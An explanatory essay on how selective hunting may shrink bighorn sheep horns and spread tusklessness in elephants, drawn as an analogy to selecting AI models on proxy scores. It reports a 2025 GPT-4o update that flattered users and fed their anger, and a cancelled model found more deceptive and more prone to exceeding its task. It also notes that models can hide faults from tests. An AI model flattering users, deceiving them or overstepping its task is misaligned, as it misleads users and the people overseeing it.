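# Trophy hunting, shrinking horns and tusks, and the selection of AI models on a visible score

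## What is selective harvest, and why compare it with selecting AI models?

Selective harvest means killing animals because of a visible trait, such as the length of a horn or a tusk. Biologists have studied it most closely in bighorn sheep, wild sheep of western North America whose males, called rams, use their heavy curled horns to fight over females. In most of the Canadian province of Alberta, a hunter may shoot a ram once its horns reach what hunters call a four-fifths curl. Alberta's *Big Game Regulations* require that a straight line from the front of the horn's base to its tip, seen in profile, pass beyond the front edge of the eye.

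A ram whose horns grow fast can reach that curl at four years old, when large horns do little for him. Pigeon, Festa-Bianchet and colleagues (2016), in *Intense selective hunting leads to artificial evolution in horn size*, estimated that such rams would have the most success with females at eight to ten, but hunters shoot them at four to seven. Long horns therefore get a ram killed two or three years before they would help him most. David Coltman, one of the biologists on that study, stressed in a University of Alberta account of the work that a dominant ram needs experience as well as large horns, and a ram shot at five doesn't live long enough to gain it.

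Becoming legal to shoot at a young age sharply reduces a ram's chance of survival. At Ram Mountain, an Alberta population that biologists have tracked since the early 1970s, hunters took about 40 per cent of the legal rams each year. *Hunting and evolution*, by Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud, estimates that a ram that becomes legal at four has about an 8 per cent chance of living to the mating season as a seven-year-old. A ram that stays illegal until eight or later has about a 60 per cent chance, because only natural causes can kill him. Four hunting seasons at 40 per cent would leave 13 per cent of rams alive (0.6⁴), and natural deaths take roughly two fifths of those, which gives the 8 per cent. Festa-Bianchet later told Town and Country Today that the harvest rate for legal rams in Alberta is hard to measure but probably lies between 40 and 70 per cent.

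Hunters who prize large horns kill the rams most likely to father large-horned sons before they have fathered many. This could make horns shrink over the generations.

AI developers also work in rounds. They produce several candidate models, score them, keep some, and build the next candidates from those. The score is only a proxy for what they want. The likeness to hunting is partial, and it is easy to get the direction of the effect wrong, so it helps to understand the biology first.

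### What hunting needs in order to change horns

Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud give the textbook conditions for evolution by selection. Individuals must differ in a trait, offspring must resemble their parents in it because genes at least partly control it, and individuals with some versions of the trait must leave more offspring than others. Where all three conditions hold, biologists expect evolution, whether the selection is natural or artificial.

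Rams differ in their horns, and some of that difference is inherited. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from additive genetic differences, on a scale from 0 to 1, where "additive" means that the effects of separate genes sum. For horns and antlers it is usually between 0.2 and 0.4, after allowing for age. Pigeon and colleagues estimated 0.397 for the length of rams' horns at Ram Mountain, with a wide interval of 0.203 to 0.534. A ram's year of birth explained almost as much of the variation, 0.363, because lambs born in a good year grow longer horns whatever their genes. Heritability describes the differences between rams in one place under the conditions there, so a value of 0.4 doesn't mean that genes build 40 per cent of a horn.

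An animal's breeding value for a trait is the part of that trait that comes from genes it can pass on. Suppose a ram's horns are 10 cm longer than average for his age, and heritability is 0.4. The best guess is that his breeding value is 4 cm above average, and that the other 6 cm came from food, weather and luck. He passes on half his genes, so if he mates with an average ewe, his sons should have horns about 2 cm longer than average. Biologists can't measure breeding value directly, so they estimate it from how closely relatives in a pedigree resemble one another.

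Genes rarely affect only one trait. Pigeon and colleagues put the genetic correlation between horn length in rams and horn length in ewes at 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. Selection against long horns in rams should therefore shorten ewes' horns too, even though hunters don't choose ewes by their horns. Biologists call this a correlated response, meaning a change in one trait caused by selection on another that shares its inherited causes.

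How much trophy hunting changes which males reproduce varies between species. If a hunter shoots the largest-horned of ten competing mountain goat males, Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud estimate that about 10 per cent of the available paternities pass to the survivors. That is an average male's share, because horn size hardly affects a goat's mating success. If the hunter shoots the dominant ram among ten bighorns, up to 35 per cent pass to the survivors. Even among bighorns, horns will evolve to be smaller only if hunting outweighs the mating advantage of large horns over many generations and a wide area. Because hunters usually select only among males, the selection is half as strong as it would be if it acted on both sexes.

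Unselected rams from protected land can undo much of the effect by breeding in hunted areas. This works less well than it could in Alberta because, as *Genetic rescue from protected areas is modulated by migration* notes, the end of the hunting season overlaps with the start of the breeding migration, so hunters shoot some of the incoming rams before they can mate.

A strict rule about horn size does not by itself produce strong selection. *Horn growth appears to decline under intense trophy hunting* makes this point by contrasting Alberta with the United States, where most jurisdictions cap the number of licences. A minimum horn size probably selects only weakly if hunters take few rams overall. Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud, who are not sceptics about hunting-induced evolution, think many present-day hunts don't meet all the conditions for it and are unlikely to cause it.

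### Three ways for average horn size to fall

Shrinking horns are not proof of evolution. At least three different things can bring the average down:

- **Genetic change.** Breeding values for horn size fall from one generation to the next.
- **A younger population.** Rams' horns keep growing throughout life. If hunters remove the older rams, the average drops even though every ram grows exactly as before, and it should recover within some years once rams live longer again.
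- **Poorer growing conditions.** Hard winters, thin forage, or more sheep sharing the same forage leave less food for each animal, and sheep then put what they have into their bodies ahead of their horns.

LaSharr, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Hunting and mountain sheep*, tested age, environment and selective harvest as separate explanations for changes in horn size, using records of rams shot in 72 hunt areas across North America between 1981 and 2016. In half of the areas, average horn size changed along with the age of the rams that hunters took. Weather and forage explained a trend in horn growth in 28 per cent of areas. After accounting for age and environment, the team found that horn size was stable or rising in about 78 per cent of areas. But horns got smaller at a given age in 44 per cent of the areas where a minimum horn shape was the only limit on hunting. The team had no pedigrees,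 so it could only infer an effect of selection from changes that age and environment didn't explain.

Age records can sometimes rule out a cause of shrinking horns. *Decrease in horn size and increase in age of trophy sheep* reports that in Alberta's records for 1974 to 2011, horns got smaller while the age of the rams that hunters shot went up. If horns had shrunk because the population was getting younger, those ages would have gone down. The rams must have been growing their horns more slowly, which either genes or growing conditions could explain. Separating those two causes requires a pedigree. Biologists have one at Ram Mountain, where Pigeon and colleagues found a genetic decline that accounted for less than half of the total shrinkage.

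### Proxies, targets and the making of a language model

Alberta's rule uses horn size because it usually indicates a ram's age, as University of Alberta's *Female bighorn sheep with smaller horns are less reproductively fit* explains. Age is the target, which is what the rule-maker cares about, and the legal curl is the proxy, which is measured in its place. A ram with fast-growing horns qualifies at four, while an old ram that has worn or broken the tips off its horns may not qualify at all. These errors are not random, because the young rams that the rule makes legal to shoot are the ones whose horns grow fastest.

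AI developers depend on proxies at nearly every stage. A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Developers set the parameters by gradient-based training. The model predicts the next piece of some text, and the training program calculates which small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, then makes those changes. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a base model.

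OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages for the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals are meant to capture whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, though OpenAI concedes that each signal "has its quirks".

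All of that alters one model. Developers also choose between whole models, because training produces saved copies, called checkpoints, and a team usually runs the same stage several times with different settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of openly published models, describes an example. Before reinforcement learning, the team varied the size of the training steps and the amount of data, looked for the best checkpoints on a suite of evaluations, and also tried each one by hand. This is a full round of selection, since some candidates drop out and the next stage starts from those that remain.

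The scores used in such choices do not always track what developers want. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a higher score after fine-tuning does not reliably predict a better model after reinforcement learning. Better predictors are the model's error on examples held back from training and whether it solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Animal breeders draw the same distinction between an animal's own size and its breeding value, which is its value as a parent.

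*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar weakness among checkpoints from a single training run. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation problems never gave the best result in 12 comparisons across three models and four mathematics benchmarks. The models were very small by current standards, so this result may not hold for the largest ones.

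A public failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. OpenAI treats its pre-release evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is", and these had generally looked good, as had an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the good results. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the launch.

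Two processes contributed to this. OpenAI believes that a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped push the model towards agreeable answers. That is gradient-based training of one model. People at the company then reviewed a finished candidate and kept it, which is selection between models. Attributing a change in later models to selection requires separating its effects from those of training, much as the sheep biologists had to separate the effects of genes from those of forage.

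### Hunting, breeding and screening

"Selection" covers practices that push in opposite directions. The middle column below assumes that later generations, or later models, inherit the trait.

| Practice | What the selector does | Direct effect on the visible trait | Closest AI practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Removes the highest-ranked | It shrinks | Holding back a model because it ranks too high on a test of dangerous ability |
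| Breeding | Keeps the highest-ranked | It grows | Continuing from the checkpoint with the best evaluation score |
| Screening | Removes those with a visible fault | The visible fault becomes rarer | Rejecting a candidate that fails a safety test |

Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud describe a breeding experiment in which researchers selected very strongly for large antlers in captive white-tailed deer. Over about four generations, the deer's trophy score rose by roughly 90 per cent, and the share of yearling males with eight or more antler points rose from 3 to 48 per cent. Red deer managers in central Europe do something like screening in the wild when they cull males with small antlers. This may offset any effect of trophy hunters killing males with large antlers.

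Selecting AI models is usually closer to breeding than to trophy hunting. A developer who keeps the top-scoring model should expect scores to rise, as antler size did in the deer experiment, rather than fall, as horn size does under hunting. If anything gets worse, it will be the quality the developer wants, or an unmeasured trait that shares causes with the score. There was little room for this in the deer experiment because the researchers measured the same trait they wanted to improve, whereas AI developers use a test score to select for a useful and honest assistant.

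Screening AI models for faults resembles trophy hunting. Both remove candidates in which a trait shows, and later generations come from the rest. A ram can avoid being shot because his horns grow slowly. A model can pass a test because it lacks the fault, or because it has the fault in a form the test misses. However, hunters prize the trait they remove, while developers want to get rid of the fault.

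OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to internal testing, and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported the company's confirmation. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model.

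A dead ram fathers no more lambs, but an AI model that is never released can still contribute to later models, because its developer keeps the weights (the trained parameters) and can reuse its data, its outputs or the methods that produced it. A series of models connected in this way is called a model lineage. Whether a cancelled model remains part of the lineage depends on what the developer uses to build the next one.

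## Did trophy hunting make bighorn sheep evolve smaller horns?

According to Pigeon and colleagues, the bighorn sheep of Ram Mountain are the only sport-hunted population of hoofed mammals for which biologists have both a pedigree and horn measurements. Hunting there probably did make the sheep evolve shorter horns, but evolution accounts for only a few centimetres of a much larger decline in horn length. Biologists have argued for two decades about whether statistics can detect the evolved change.

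Ram Mountain is a rocky outcrop 30 km east of the main Canadian Rockies. Forest separates its bighorn sheep from other herds, and *No Pedigree, No Problem* describes them as genetically distant from those of the main range. Each summer researchers lure the sheep into a corral with salt, mark them, and measure each horn along its outer curve. They identify a lamb's mother by watching which ewe suckles it. Since 1988 they have identified fathers from DNA.

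Until 1996 hunters could shoot any ram with a four-fifths curl, and they took an average of 2.26 a year, about 40 per cent of the legal rams. From 1996 hunters on the mountain could shoot only rams with a full curl. The average kill dropped to 0.27 rams a year, and the hunt closed in 2011.

Hunters killed selectively. Cusson and Pelletier (2024), in *Individual behaviour, growth, survival and vulnerability to hunting in a large mammal*, followed rams from the age of one and found that those with fast-growing horns were more likely to be legal to shoot by age six, and more likely to have been shot by then. Fast growers also tended to survive better before they reached huntable age, so hunters were removing rams that had been doing well. It is harder to establish whether this changed the genes of later generations.

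### The 2003 study and its critics

In 2003 David Coltman, Marco Festa-Bianchet and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the Ram Mountain rams had evolved shorter horns and lighter bodies in response to hunting. They analysed a pedigree up to six generations deep using the animal model, a method based on the resemblance between relatives. Half-brothers share about a quarter of their genes through their common parent, even if they were born years apart. If their horns are more alike than those of unrelated rams, after allowing for age and conditions, shared genes are the likely reason. The model uses all the relationships in the pedigree to estimate each animal's breeding value. Coltman's team found that the average estimate for each birth year had declined over about 30 years.

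Other biologists then showed that studies of wild animals had trusted such estimates too much. Pigeon and colleagues credit the criticisms to Postma in 2006 and to Hadfield and colleagues a few years later. An estimated breeding value depends partly on the animal's own measurements. If lambs born in the 1990s grew shorter horns because they had less to eat, some of the difference will be counted as genetic unless the model fully allows for the poorer conditions. The estimates also contain errors that relatives tend to share, which makes a trend line through the yearly averages look more certain than it is.

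Genetic drift, or change by chance, is a further problem in a small flock. A few rams father many of the lambs, and each passes on a random half of his genes, so the average breeding value can rise or fall over the years even if nothing favours long or short horns. Ram Mountain had an average of 28.5 adult rams, and only eight in its worst year, so drift could have had a substantial effect there.

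### The 2016 reanalysis

Pigeon's team, which included Coltman and Festa-Bianchet, redid the analysis to meet these objections. They added nine years of data, for a total of 39, and used 2,295 sets of measurements from 1,007 sheep of both sexes. Their model had separate terms for the year of a sheep's birth and the year of measurement, to account for the effects of weather, forage and crowding. These terms can also absorb part of a real genetic trend, so the test tends to underestimate evolution. For horn length, they used only sheep aged two to four, because older sheep often have broken horns and hunters have already killed many of the longest-horned rams.

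The team accounted for the errors by drawing a thousand complete sets of breeding values, all compatible with the data, and calculating a trend from each. To account for drift, they passed random breeding values down the real pedigree and recorded the trends that arose by chance.

Between 1973 and 1996, the breeding value for ram horn length fell by 0.119 cm a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.006 to 0.248. It fell faster than simulated genetic drift in 90.1 per cent of comparisons. Two simpler versions of the model gave figures of 87.4 and 98.5 per cent.

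Ninety per cent is good evidence, but biologists usually ask for 95 per cent. The other 9.9 per cent is how often simulated drift matched or outpaced the estimated fall, though Pigeon and colleagues describe it as the probability that drift alone caused the change. A biologist who began by doubting that hunting could have this effect should put that probability higher than one in ten.

The team also calculated how fast horns should have evolved. In theory, a trait's average shifts each generation by its genetic covariance with fitness, which here measures how much genes for long horns go together with leaving more offspring. Because the team didn't know who had fathered the early lambs, they used lifespan as a proxy for reproductive success. Rams with genes for long horns died younger, which gave a predicted fall in horn length of 0.76 cm a generation. Fathers at Ram Mountain were 7.3 years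 old on average, so this comes to 0.104 cm a year, close to the estimated 0.119. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers come from the same sheep and the same pedigree. The estimated trend also didn't differ significantly from the simulations of drift or from those of no lasting change.

A more persuasive check comes from measurements that hunters ignored.

| Measurement | Genetic correlation with ram horn length | Change in breeding value, 1973–1996 (cm a year) | Probability of a steeper fall than drift |
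|---|---|---|---|
| Ram horn length | 1 | −0.119 | 90.1% |
| Ewe horn length | 0.92 | −0.027 | 81.6% |
| Ram horn base (circumference) | 0.88 | −0.030 | 79.6% |
| Ewe horn base (circumference) | 0.19 | +0.005 | No fall |

Ewes lived on the same mountain in the same years, so if worsening conditions had biased the breeding values, the values for ewe horn base should have fallen too. Instead, the values for ewe horn length and ram horn base, which share most of their genetic causes with ram horn length, fell along with it, while those for ewe horn base, which shares few, did not. A correlated response to hunting would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the 95 per cent intervals for both declines include zero.

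After 1996, with hunting almost ended, the decline in ram horn length appeared to stop. The estimated trend was a rise of 0.053 cm a year, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.174 cm to a rise of 0.282 cm. That range includes the earlier rate of decline, so the halt isn't certain. By then the flock had shrunk, partly because cougars were killing sheep, and it averaged only 17 rams. Pigeon and colleagues estimated an 89.4 per cent probability that the trend was higher after 1996 than before, but that includes the possibility that horns were still shrinking, only more slowly.

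Breeding values did not clearly recover either. The team expects recovery to be slow, because the natural advantage of long horns is probably weaker than the disadvantage hunters imposed, and the period after 1996 covered only 2.2 generations.

### The case against rapid evolution

Lochran Traill, Susanne Schindler and Tim Coulson had argued in 2014 that demography, meaning the numbers, ages and sexes of the animals in the flock, explained what had happened at Ram Mountain. Malory (2014), in *Is trophy hunting affecting bighorn sheep evolution?*, describes how they built a model from the flock's records. The model tracked how many sheep there were of each size, age and sex, and how they survived, grew and bred. The team used body mass rather than horn size because there was too little field data on horns, and because heavier sheep tend to have larger horns.

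They then raised the death rate of older males weighing more than 100 kg, as trophy hunters would. The size that later generations inherited hardly changed, but the older males became lighter on average and females made up a larger share of the flock.

Losing the older males does lower a flock's average, but that can't account for much of the shrinkage in Pigeon's data, which compared sheep of the same age. The model also had a flaw that affects its conclusion about inheritance, as Hedrick, Coltman and others argued in their published reply, "Not surprisingly, no inheritance of a trait results in no evolution". The model linked a parent's mass at conception to the offspring's mass at weaning. A heavy ram's lambs tend to become heavy adults but aren't noticeably heavy at weaning, so the model included almost no inheritance from fathers. The link with the mother's mass explained only about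 5 per cent of the variation, although adult mass is strongly heritable in this flock.

A second model, from a team that included all three of the same researchers, avoids that flaw. Coulson, Schindler and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Evolutionary Consequences of Trophy Hunting on a Quantitative Trait*, set out to find how fast hunting could shrink horns even in theory. In their model, fathers and mothers pass on breeding values in the normal way. A ram's horn length is the sum of two parts:

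Z = A + E

Here Z is horn length, A is the ram's breeding value, and E is everything else, drawn at random. The average horn length starts at 70 cm, about right for a four-year-old ram. In each generation, hunters remove between a quarter and all of the rams with above-average horns, and the surviving rams share the matings. Each lamb's breeding value is the average of its parents' values, plus some random variation.

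With a starting heritability of 0.6, average horn length fell from 70 cm to between 57 and 62.5 cm over 100 generations. It took at least 40 generations to move clearly away from its starting value. The change slowed partly because hunting used up the genetic variation. When the researchers replenished that variation every generation and had hunters kill every above-average ram, a clear change still took 10 to 20 generations, and horns shrank less than a fifth as fast as Coltman's team had reported.

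Coulson and colleagues conclude that the fastest evolution possible under standard theory is 10 to 100 times slower than the fastest recorded changes. They think even this estimate is too high because of two simplifications in their model. Long horns bring no natural advantage for hunting to overcome, and when hunters kill a large ram, the small-horned survivors get as much of his share of the matings as the remaining large ones do. The team also found that selection on an unmeasured, genetically linked trait couldn't account for the rapid evolution that had been claimed.

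This is a strong argument against evolution having produced the whole fall in horn length at Ram Mountain, but a much weaker one against the 2016 estimate. Coulson and colleagues accept that the decline in breeding values that Pigeon estimated "seems consistent with the small evolutionary effects we predict". They call it implausible that evolution caused the much larger fall in the horns themselves.

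They also acknowledge that they did not fit their model to bighorn sheep, which affects their limit on how fast horns can shrink. Their first simulation gave horn length a variance of 5 cm², while Pigeon's figures imply about 45 cm² at Ram Mountain (a genetic variance of 17.9 divided by a heritability of 0.397). When horn length varies more, the rams that hunters remove are further above average, so average horn length falls more each generation. The breeder's equation, the standard formula for the response to selection, gives a fall of about 1.1 cm per generation with the Ram Mountain values if hunters kill every above-average ram before he breeds.

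Pigeon's central estimate works out at 0.87 cm a generation. That is possible but seems high, because it is close to the figure for such an extreme cull, and hunters at Ram Mountain spared many above-average rams. However, a dominant bighorn fathers far more than an equal share of lambs, so killing him early has a larger effect than it does in the model. The true figure may well be below 0.87 cm, and the interval around Pigeon's estimate extends down to about 0.04 cm.

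Coulson and colleagues wanted to settle this with the original data, but complained that they couldn't get it. Pigeon's team had embargoed the data for ten years and offered it only to people who wanted to collaborate or repeat the analysis. The Dryad archive now lists the measurements and pedigree, in files dated April 2022, under the title *Data from: Intense selective hunting leads to artificial evolution in horn size*.

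### How much of the shrinkage was genetic?

Comparing the genetic change with the total shrinkage resolves much of the disagreement. Heavy hunting lowered the breeding value for horn length by 0.119 cm a year, or about 2.7 cm over 23 years. That is roughly 4 per cent of a 70 cm horn, but horns shrank by nearly 30 per cent over the same period.

Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud give a slightly lower figure, 2.6 cm, and calculate that it makes up 17 per cent of the total fall. They also point out that Coltman's team never stated in the 2003 study what share of the shrinkage was genetic. One of the study's graphs implied a genetic fall of about 2.25 cm, and another showed horns becoming about 20 cm shorter. Many readers, including some critics, took the larger number as the size of the evolutionary change. Coulson and colleagues, for example, understood the study as attributing the fall mostly to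 evolution, and they tested that claim.

The two camps therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both can accept that hunting may have caused a little evolution, and that more than four fifths of the shrinkage had other causes. One important cause was crowding. Horn length had stayed stable earlier, while researchers kept numbers down by removing ewes, but it fell as the number of sheep on the mountain doubled. After 1996, when the flock became very small, horn length recovered by about 13 per cent, probably because each sheep had more food. Breeding values stayed roughly flat during the recovery.

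Because the rule sets a sharp cut-off, a change of 2.6 cm in horn length can still determine whether a ram lives. Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud estimate that it lowers a young adult's chance of being legal to shoot from 38 to 24 per cent. If hunters kill 40 per cent of legal rams, his yearly risk of being shot drops from about 15 per cent to about 10 per cent.

The calculation doesn't show that hunting caused the 2.7 cm, and the doubts about drift remain. Estimates of heritability, which sets how quickly a trait can respond to selection, also vary widely for this flock. Coulson and colleagues cite about 0.7 from the 2003 study, and Pigeon's team estimated 0.397. Miller, Festa-Bianchet and Coltman (2018), in *Genomic analysis of morphometric traits in bighorn sheep*, found only 0.15 to 0.23 across horn length, horn base and body mass. Direct evidence from DNA would help, but Festa-Bianchet and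 Mysterud knew of no study that had linked a change in horns or antlers to a change in gene frequencies. Such a genetic change is hard to find because many genes probably affect a bighorn's horns, each only slightly.

Researchers also disagree about what wildlife managers should do with an uncertain result. Coulson and colleagues advised them not to base policy on either Ram Mountain study until someone had fitted a suitable model to the data. Festa-Bianchet, however, writes in *Trophy Hunting and Artificial Selection for Small Horns in Mountain Ungulates* (Conservation Frontlines, 2019) that managers face "manufactured uncertainty", and that heavy selective hunting of mountain sheep creates a "perfect storm" for evolution. He adds that after other biologists pointed out errors in a paper by one critic, James Heffelfinger, Heffelfinger conceded that Alberta's rules may have caused an evolutionary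 response. Festa-Bianchet is not neutral, as he worked on both Ram Mountain studies, but he also insists that most trophy hunting doesn't have this effect and complains that opponents of hunting have misused his results.

### Are horns shrinking elsewhere?

If hunting makes horns evolve to be smaller, they should shrink most where hunters kill the most fast-growing rams at a young age. Some comparisons fit this prediction. Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud cite a study of Stone's sheep, a wild sheep of northern British Columbia, in which horns became smaller in a heavily hunted area but not in a more lightly hunted one over the same years. In the areas where horn size held steady, according to Conservation Frontlines, about 70 per cent of the rams that hunters took were eight or older. In Alberta, when bighorn horns were declining in the 1980s and early 1990s, up to a quarter of the rams taken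 were four or five years old.

The much larger survey by LaSharr and colleagues, including Heffelfinger, seemed to point to the opposite conclusion, with stable or growing horns in most areas. The team used 24,786 records of rams shot by hunters to estimate how large the horns of each group of birth years would have been at age seven. They also sorted the areas by how strongly their hunting rules should select against large horns. Horns shrank in 7 of the 16 areas with the strongest expected selection, in 3 of 22 with moderate selection, and in 6 of 34 with weak selection. Shrinking horns were therefore most common where expected selection was strongest, but no more common under moderate selection than under weak selection.

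In *Horn growth appears to decline under intense trophy hunting*, Michael Morrissey, Anne Hubbs and Festa-Bianchet object to how LaSharr's team used the word "stable". The team counted an area as stable whenever the 95 per cent interval around its trend included zero, which can happen in an area with few rams even if horns are changing substantially. Kananaskis North in Alberta was one of the best-sampled areas, with 344 rams over 24 years. Its interval still ran from a fall of 0.12 cm a year to a rise of 0.14 cm, so horns there could have lost or gained more than 2 cm over the period.

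Morrissey's team pooled data from the areas instead of judging each one separately. Across the Alberta areas whose rules had stayed the same, horn size at age seven fell by an average of 0.08 cm a year (interval 0.05 to 0.12), and the team estimates that it fell in 95 per cent of those areas. In the United States the average fall was 0.02 cm a year, with an interval that included zero, and about 57 per cent of areas showed a decline. These figures are for trophy scores, which add up several measurements of each horn, so they aren't directly comparable with the Ram Mountain figures for length. But the pooled analysis is clearly better for the narrower question of whether horns shrank across Alberta. Hubbs, an Alberta government biologist, co-wrote both papers.

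### Why hunters' records hide a decline

Records of dead rams can also understate a decline where the law sets a minimum horn size, because rams with smaller horns can't be legally shot and so never enter the records. Suppose that average horn length in a population falls by 10 cm, from 90 to 80 cm, and hunters may take only rams with horns longer than 100 cm. Morrissey and his co-authors calculate that the average among legal rams falls by only about 1.5 cm, from 105.25 to 103.73 cm.

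The formula behind this assumes that horn lengths follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of the animals above a threshold t is then:

μ + σ × φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (t − μ) ÷ σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of rams above the threshold. The figures in the example correspond to a standard deviation of 10 cm. At first the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, and about 16 per cent of rams exceed it. After the decline it is two standard deviations above the mean, and about 2 per cent do. The number of legal rams has fallen by six sevenths, but most of those that remain are only slightly above the threshold, as most legal rams were before the decline.

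The example uses a large drop and an absolute cut-off. With a softer cut-off, where longer horns only raise the chance of a ram being shot, the same 10 cm decline would appear as about 3.3 cm. At Ram Mountain, researchers measured living rams as well as dead ones. Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud report that analyzing only the dead rams would have revealed just half of the decline in horn length.

LaSharr's team had anticipated this objection. They simulated 180 populations with rising, falling or stable horn sizes, and their method detected every rise and fall. According to Morrissey and colleagues, however, the simulated hunters chose rams that were large compared with the current average. As horns shrank, the cut-off fell too, so the average horn size of the killed rams fell as much as the population's. This assumption may fit the United States, where hunters with scarce licences can often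 choose among several legal rams, but it doesn't fit Alberta, where the legal curl stays fixed and legal rams are scarce.

Adjusting for age also hides some of the decline. Fast-growing rams enter the records young and slow-growing ones enter old, so horns appear to grow more slowly with age than they really do. LaSharr's team used growth curves from these records to estimate horn size at seven. Because the curves are too flat, they overestimate how large an older ram's horns were at that age. When growth slows in a population, hunters kill rams at older ages, so more of the estimates are too high. For both reasons, the true decline in Alberta was probably steeper than 0.08 cm a year.

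None of this shows that the decline is genetic. Morrissey and colleagues call a trend in body measurements weak evidence of evolution, even after adjusting for weather and forage. LaSharr's team had no reliable counts of sheep for most areas and no measure of disease, though sheep numbers and disease could each have a large effect. *Disease and secondary sexual traits* (2022), a study of rams' horns in 12 herds in the western United States, attributes reductions of 12 to 35 per cent to pneumonia. The stronger decline in Alberta is what we would expect from hunting-induced evolution, and there is some genetic evidence from Ram Mountain that such evolution can happen there. It is unknown how much of the province-wide decline it explains.

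### Smaller-horned ewes start breeding later

Hunting rams for their horns could also affect how fast a population grows, because ewes inherit many of the same genes. Deakin, Festa-Bianchet and colleagues (2022), in *Ewe are what ewe wear*, looked for a link between horn size and reproduction in the ewes of Ram Mountain, using data that covered 45 years, according to the University of Alberta. Town and Country Today reports that ewes with long horns usually had their first lamb by age three, and ewes with short horns by age five. Horn length was not associated with fecundity.

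Samuel Deakin, who led the study, doesn't think the horns themselves make the difference, since there is no evidence that ewes use them to compete. Genes that affect horn growth may also affect how early a ewe can breed. If so, when hunters kill large-horned rams before they reproduce, the next generation of ewes could start breeding later, and the flock would grow more slowly.

Deakin and colleagues present this as a risk, and the size of the genetic change suggests that any effect so far has been modest. Pigeon's estimates imply that the breeding value for ewe horn length fell by about 0.6 cm during the 23 years of heavy hunting, though they are also consistent with no fall. A fall of 0.6 cm is less than a quarter of the standard deviation in horn length among ewes of the same age. If hunting has delayed the average ewe's first lamb, the delay is probably far shorter than the two-year difference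 between long-horned and short-horned ewes.

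## Why did so many elephants lose their tusks?

Tusks are upper incisors that grow for most of an elephant's life, but a few African elephants never grow them. *Under poaching pressure, elephants are evolving to lose their tusks* (Maron, 2018) reports that about 2 to 4 per cent of females are normally tuskless, and that the trait is extremely rare in males. But about half of the females that lived through the civil war in Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park have no tusks. Poachers killed most of the tusked females for ivory, and the tuskless survivors passed the trait on to about half of their daughters. This change was faster than any that biologists have found in the horns of bighorn sheep, and its genetic basis is clearer.

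### Gorongosa before and after the war

The war lasted from 1977 to 1992, and armies on both sides killed elephants for ivory. Aerial surveys counted 2,542 elephants in the park in 1972 and 242 in 2000. *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants* (Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) used old films to estimate how common tusklessness was before the war. Joyce Poole, an elephant biologist on the research team, found 54 adult females in fourteen videos shot before 1972, and ten of them (18.5 per cent) had no tusks. Among 108 females that survived the war, 55 (50.9 per cent) were tuskless, as were 30 (33 per cent) of 91 females born between about 1995 and 2004.

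Killing tusked females was enough to raise the tuskless share of those left from 18.5 to 50.9 per cent, even without any births. The evidence for evolution comes from the daughters who grew up after the war, 33 per cent of whom were tuskless. That evidence is weaker, because the difference from the pre-war share is only just statistically significant (P = 0.046).

When a population shrinks by nine tenths, the survivors may differ from the dead by luck. Campbell-Staton's team therefore simulated the decline with tusked and tuskless females equally likely to survive. If half of the elephants were female, as the team assumed, about 235 of the 1,271 females in 1972 were tuskless. By chance alone, the 121 surviving females would include about 22 tuskless ones, and rarely more than 30. The share observed after the war implies about 62 tuskless females. The team estimated the probability of such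 an increase without selection at 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

They then repeated the calculation with unequal odds of survival. In the best fit, a tuskless female was 5.13 times as likely to survive as a tusked one (95 per cent interval 3.98 to 6.60). Roughly a quarter of tuskless females survived, compared with 6 per cent of tusked females.

Both calculations, as the team describes them, take the pre-war share as exactly 18.5 per cent. With only 54 filmed females, the true share could be anywhere from about 10 to 31 per cent from sampling error alone, and the sample could also be skewed because the people filming may have followed particular families. If the true share was 31 per cent, tuskless females survived at a little over twice the rate of tusked ones. Poaching would still be by far the best explanation, but the published interval understates the uncertainty in the factor of five.

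Tusklessness could spread this quickly because it was already common. Shooting elephants, like rejecting faulty AI models, only changes which existing variants remain. If no female in Gorongosa had been tuskless in 1977, tusklessness could not have spread until a new mutation arose, and fifteen years is less than one elephant generation.

### How mothers pass on tusklessness

Nobody has recorded a tuskless male in Gorongosa, although poachers prize males most because their tusks are larger. The lack of recorded tuskless males suggested that a gene on the X chromosome was involved. A female elephant has two X chromosomes, while a male has only one, which he inherits from his mother. Campbell-Staton and his co-authors proposed that one copy of a variant on the X stops a female from growing tusks, and that a male embryo with the variant dies because he has no second X to compensate.

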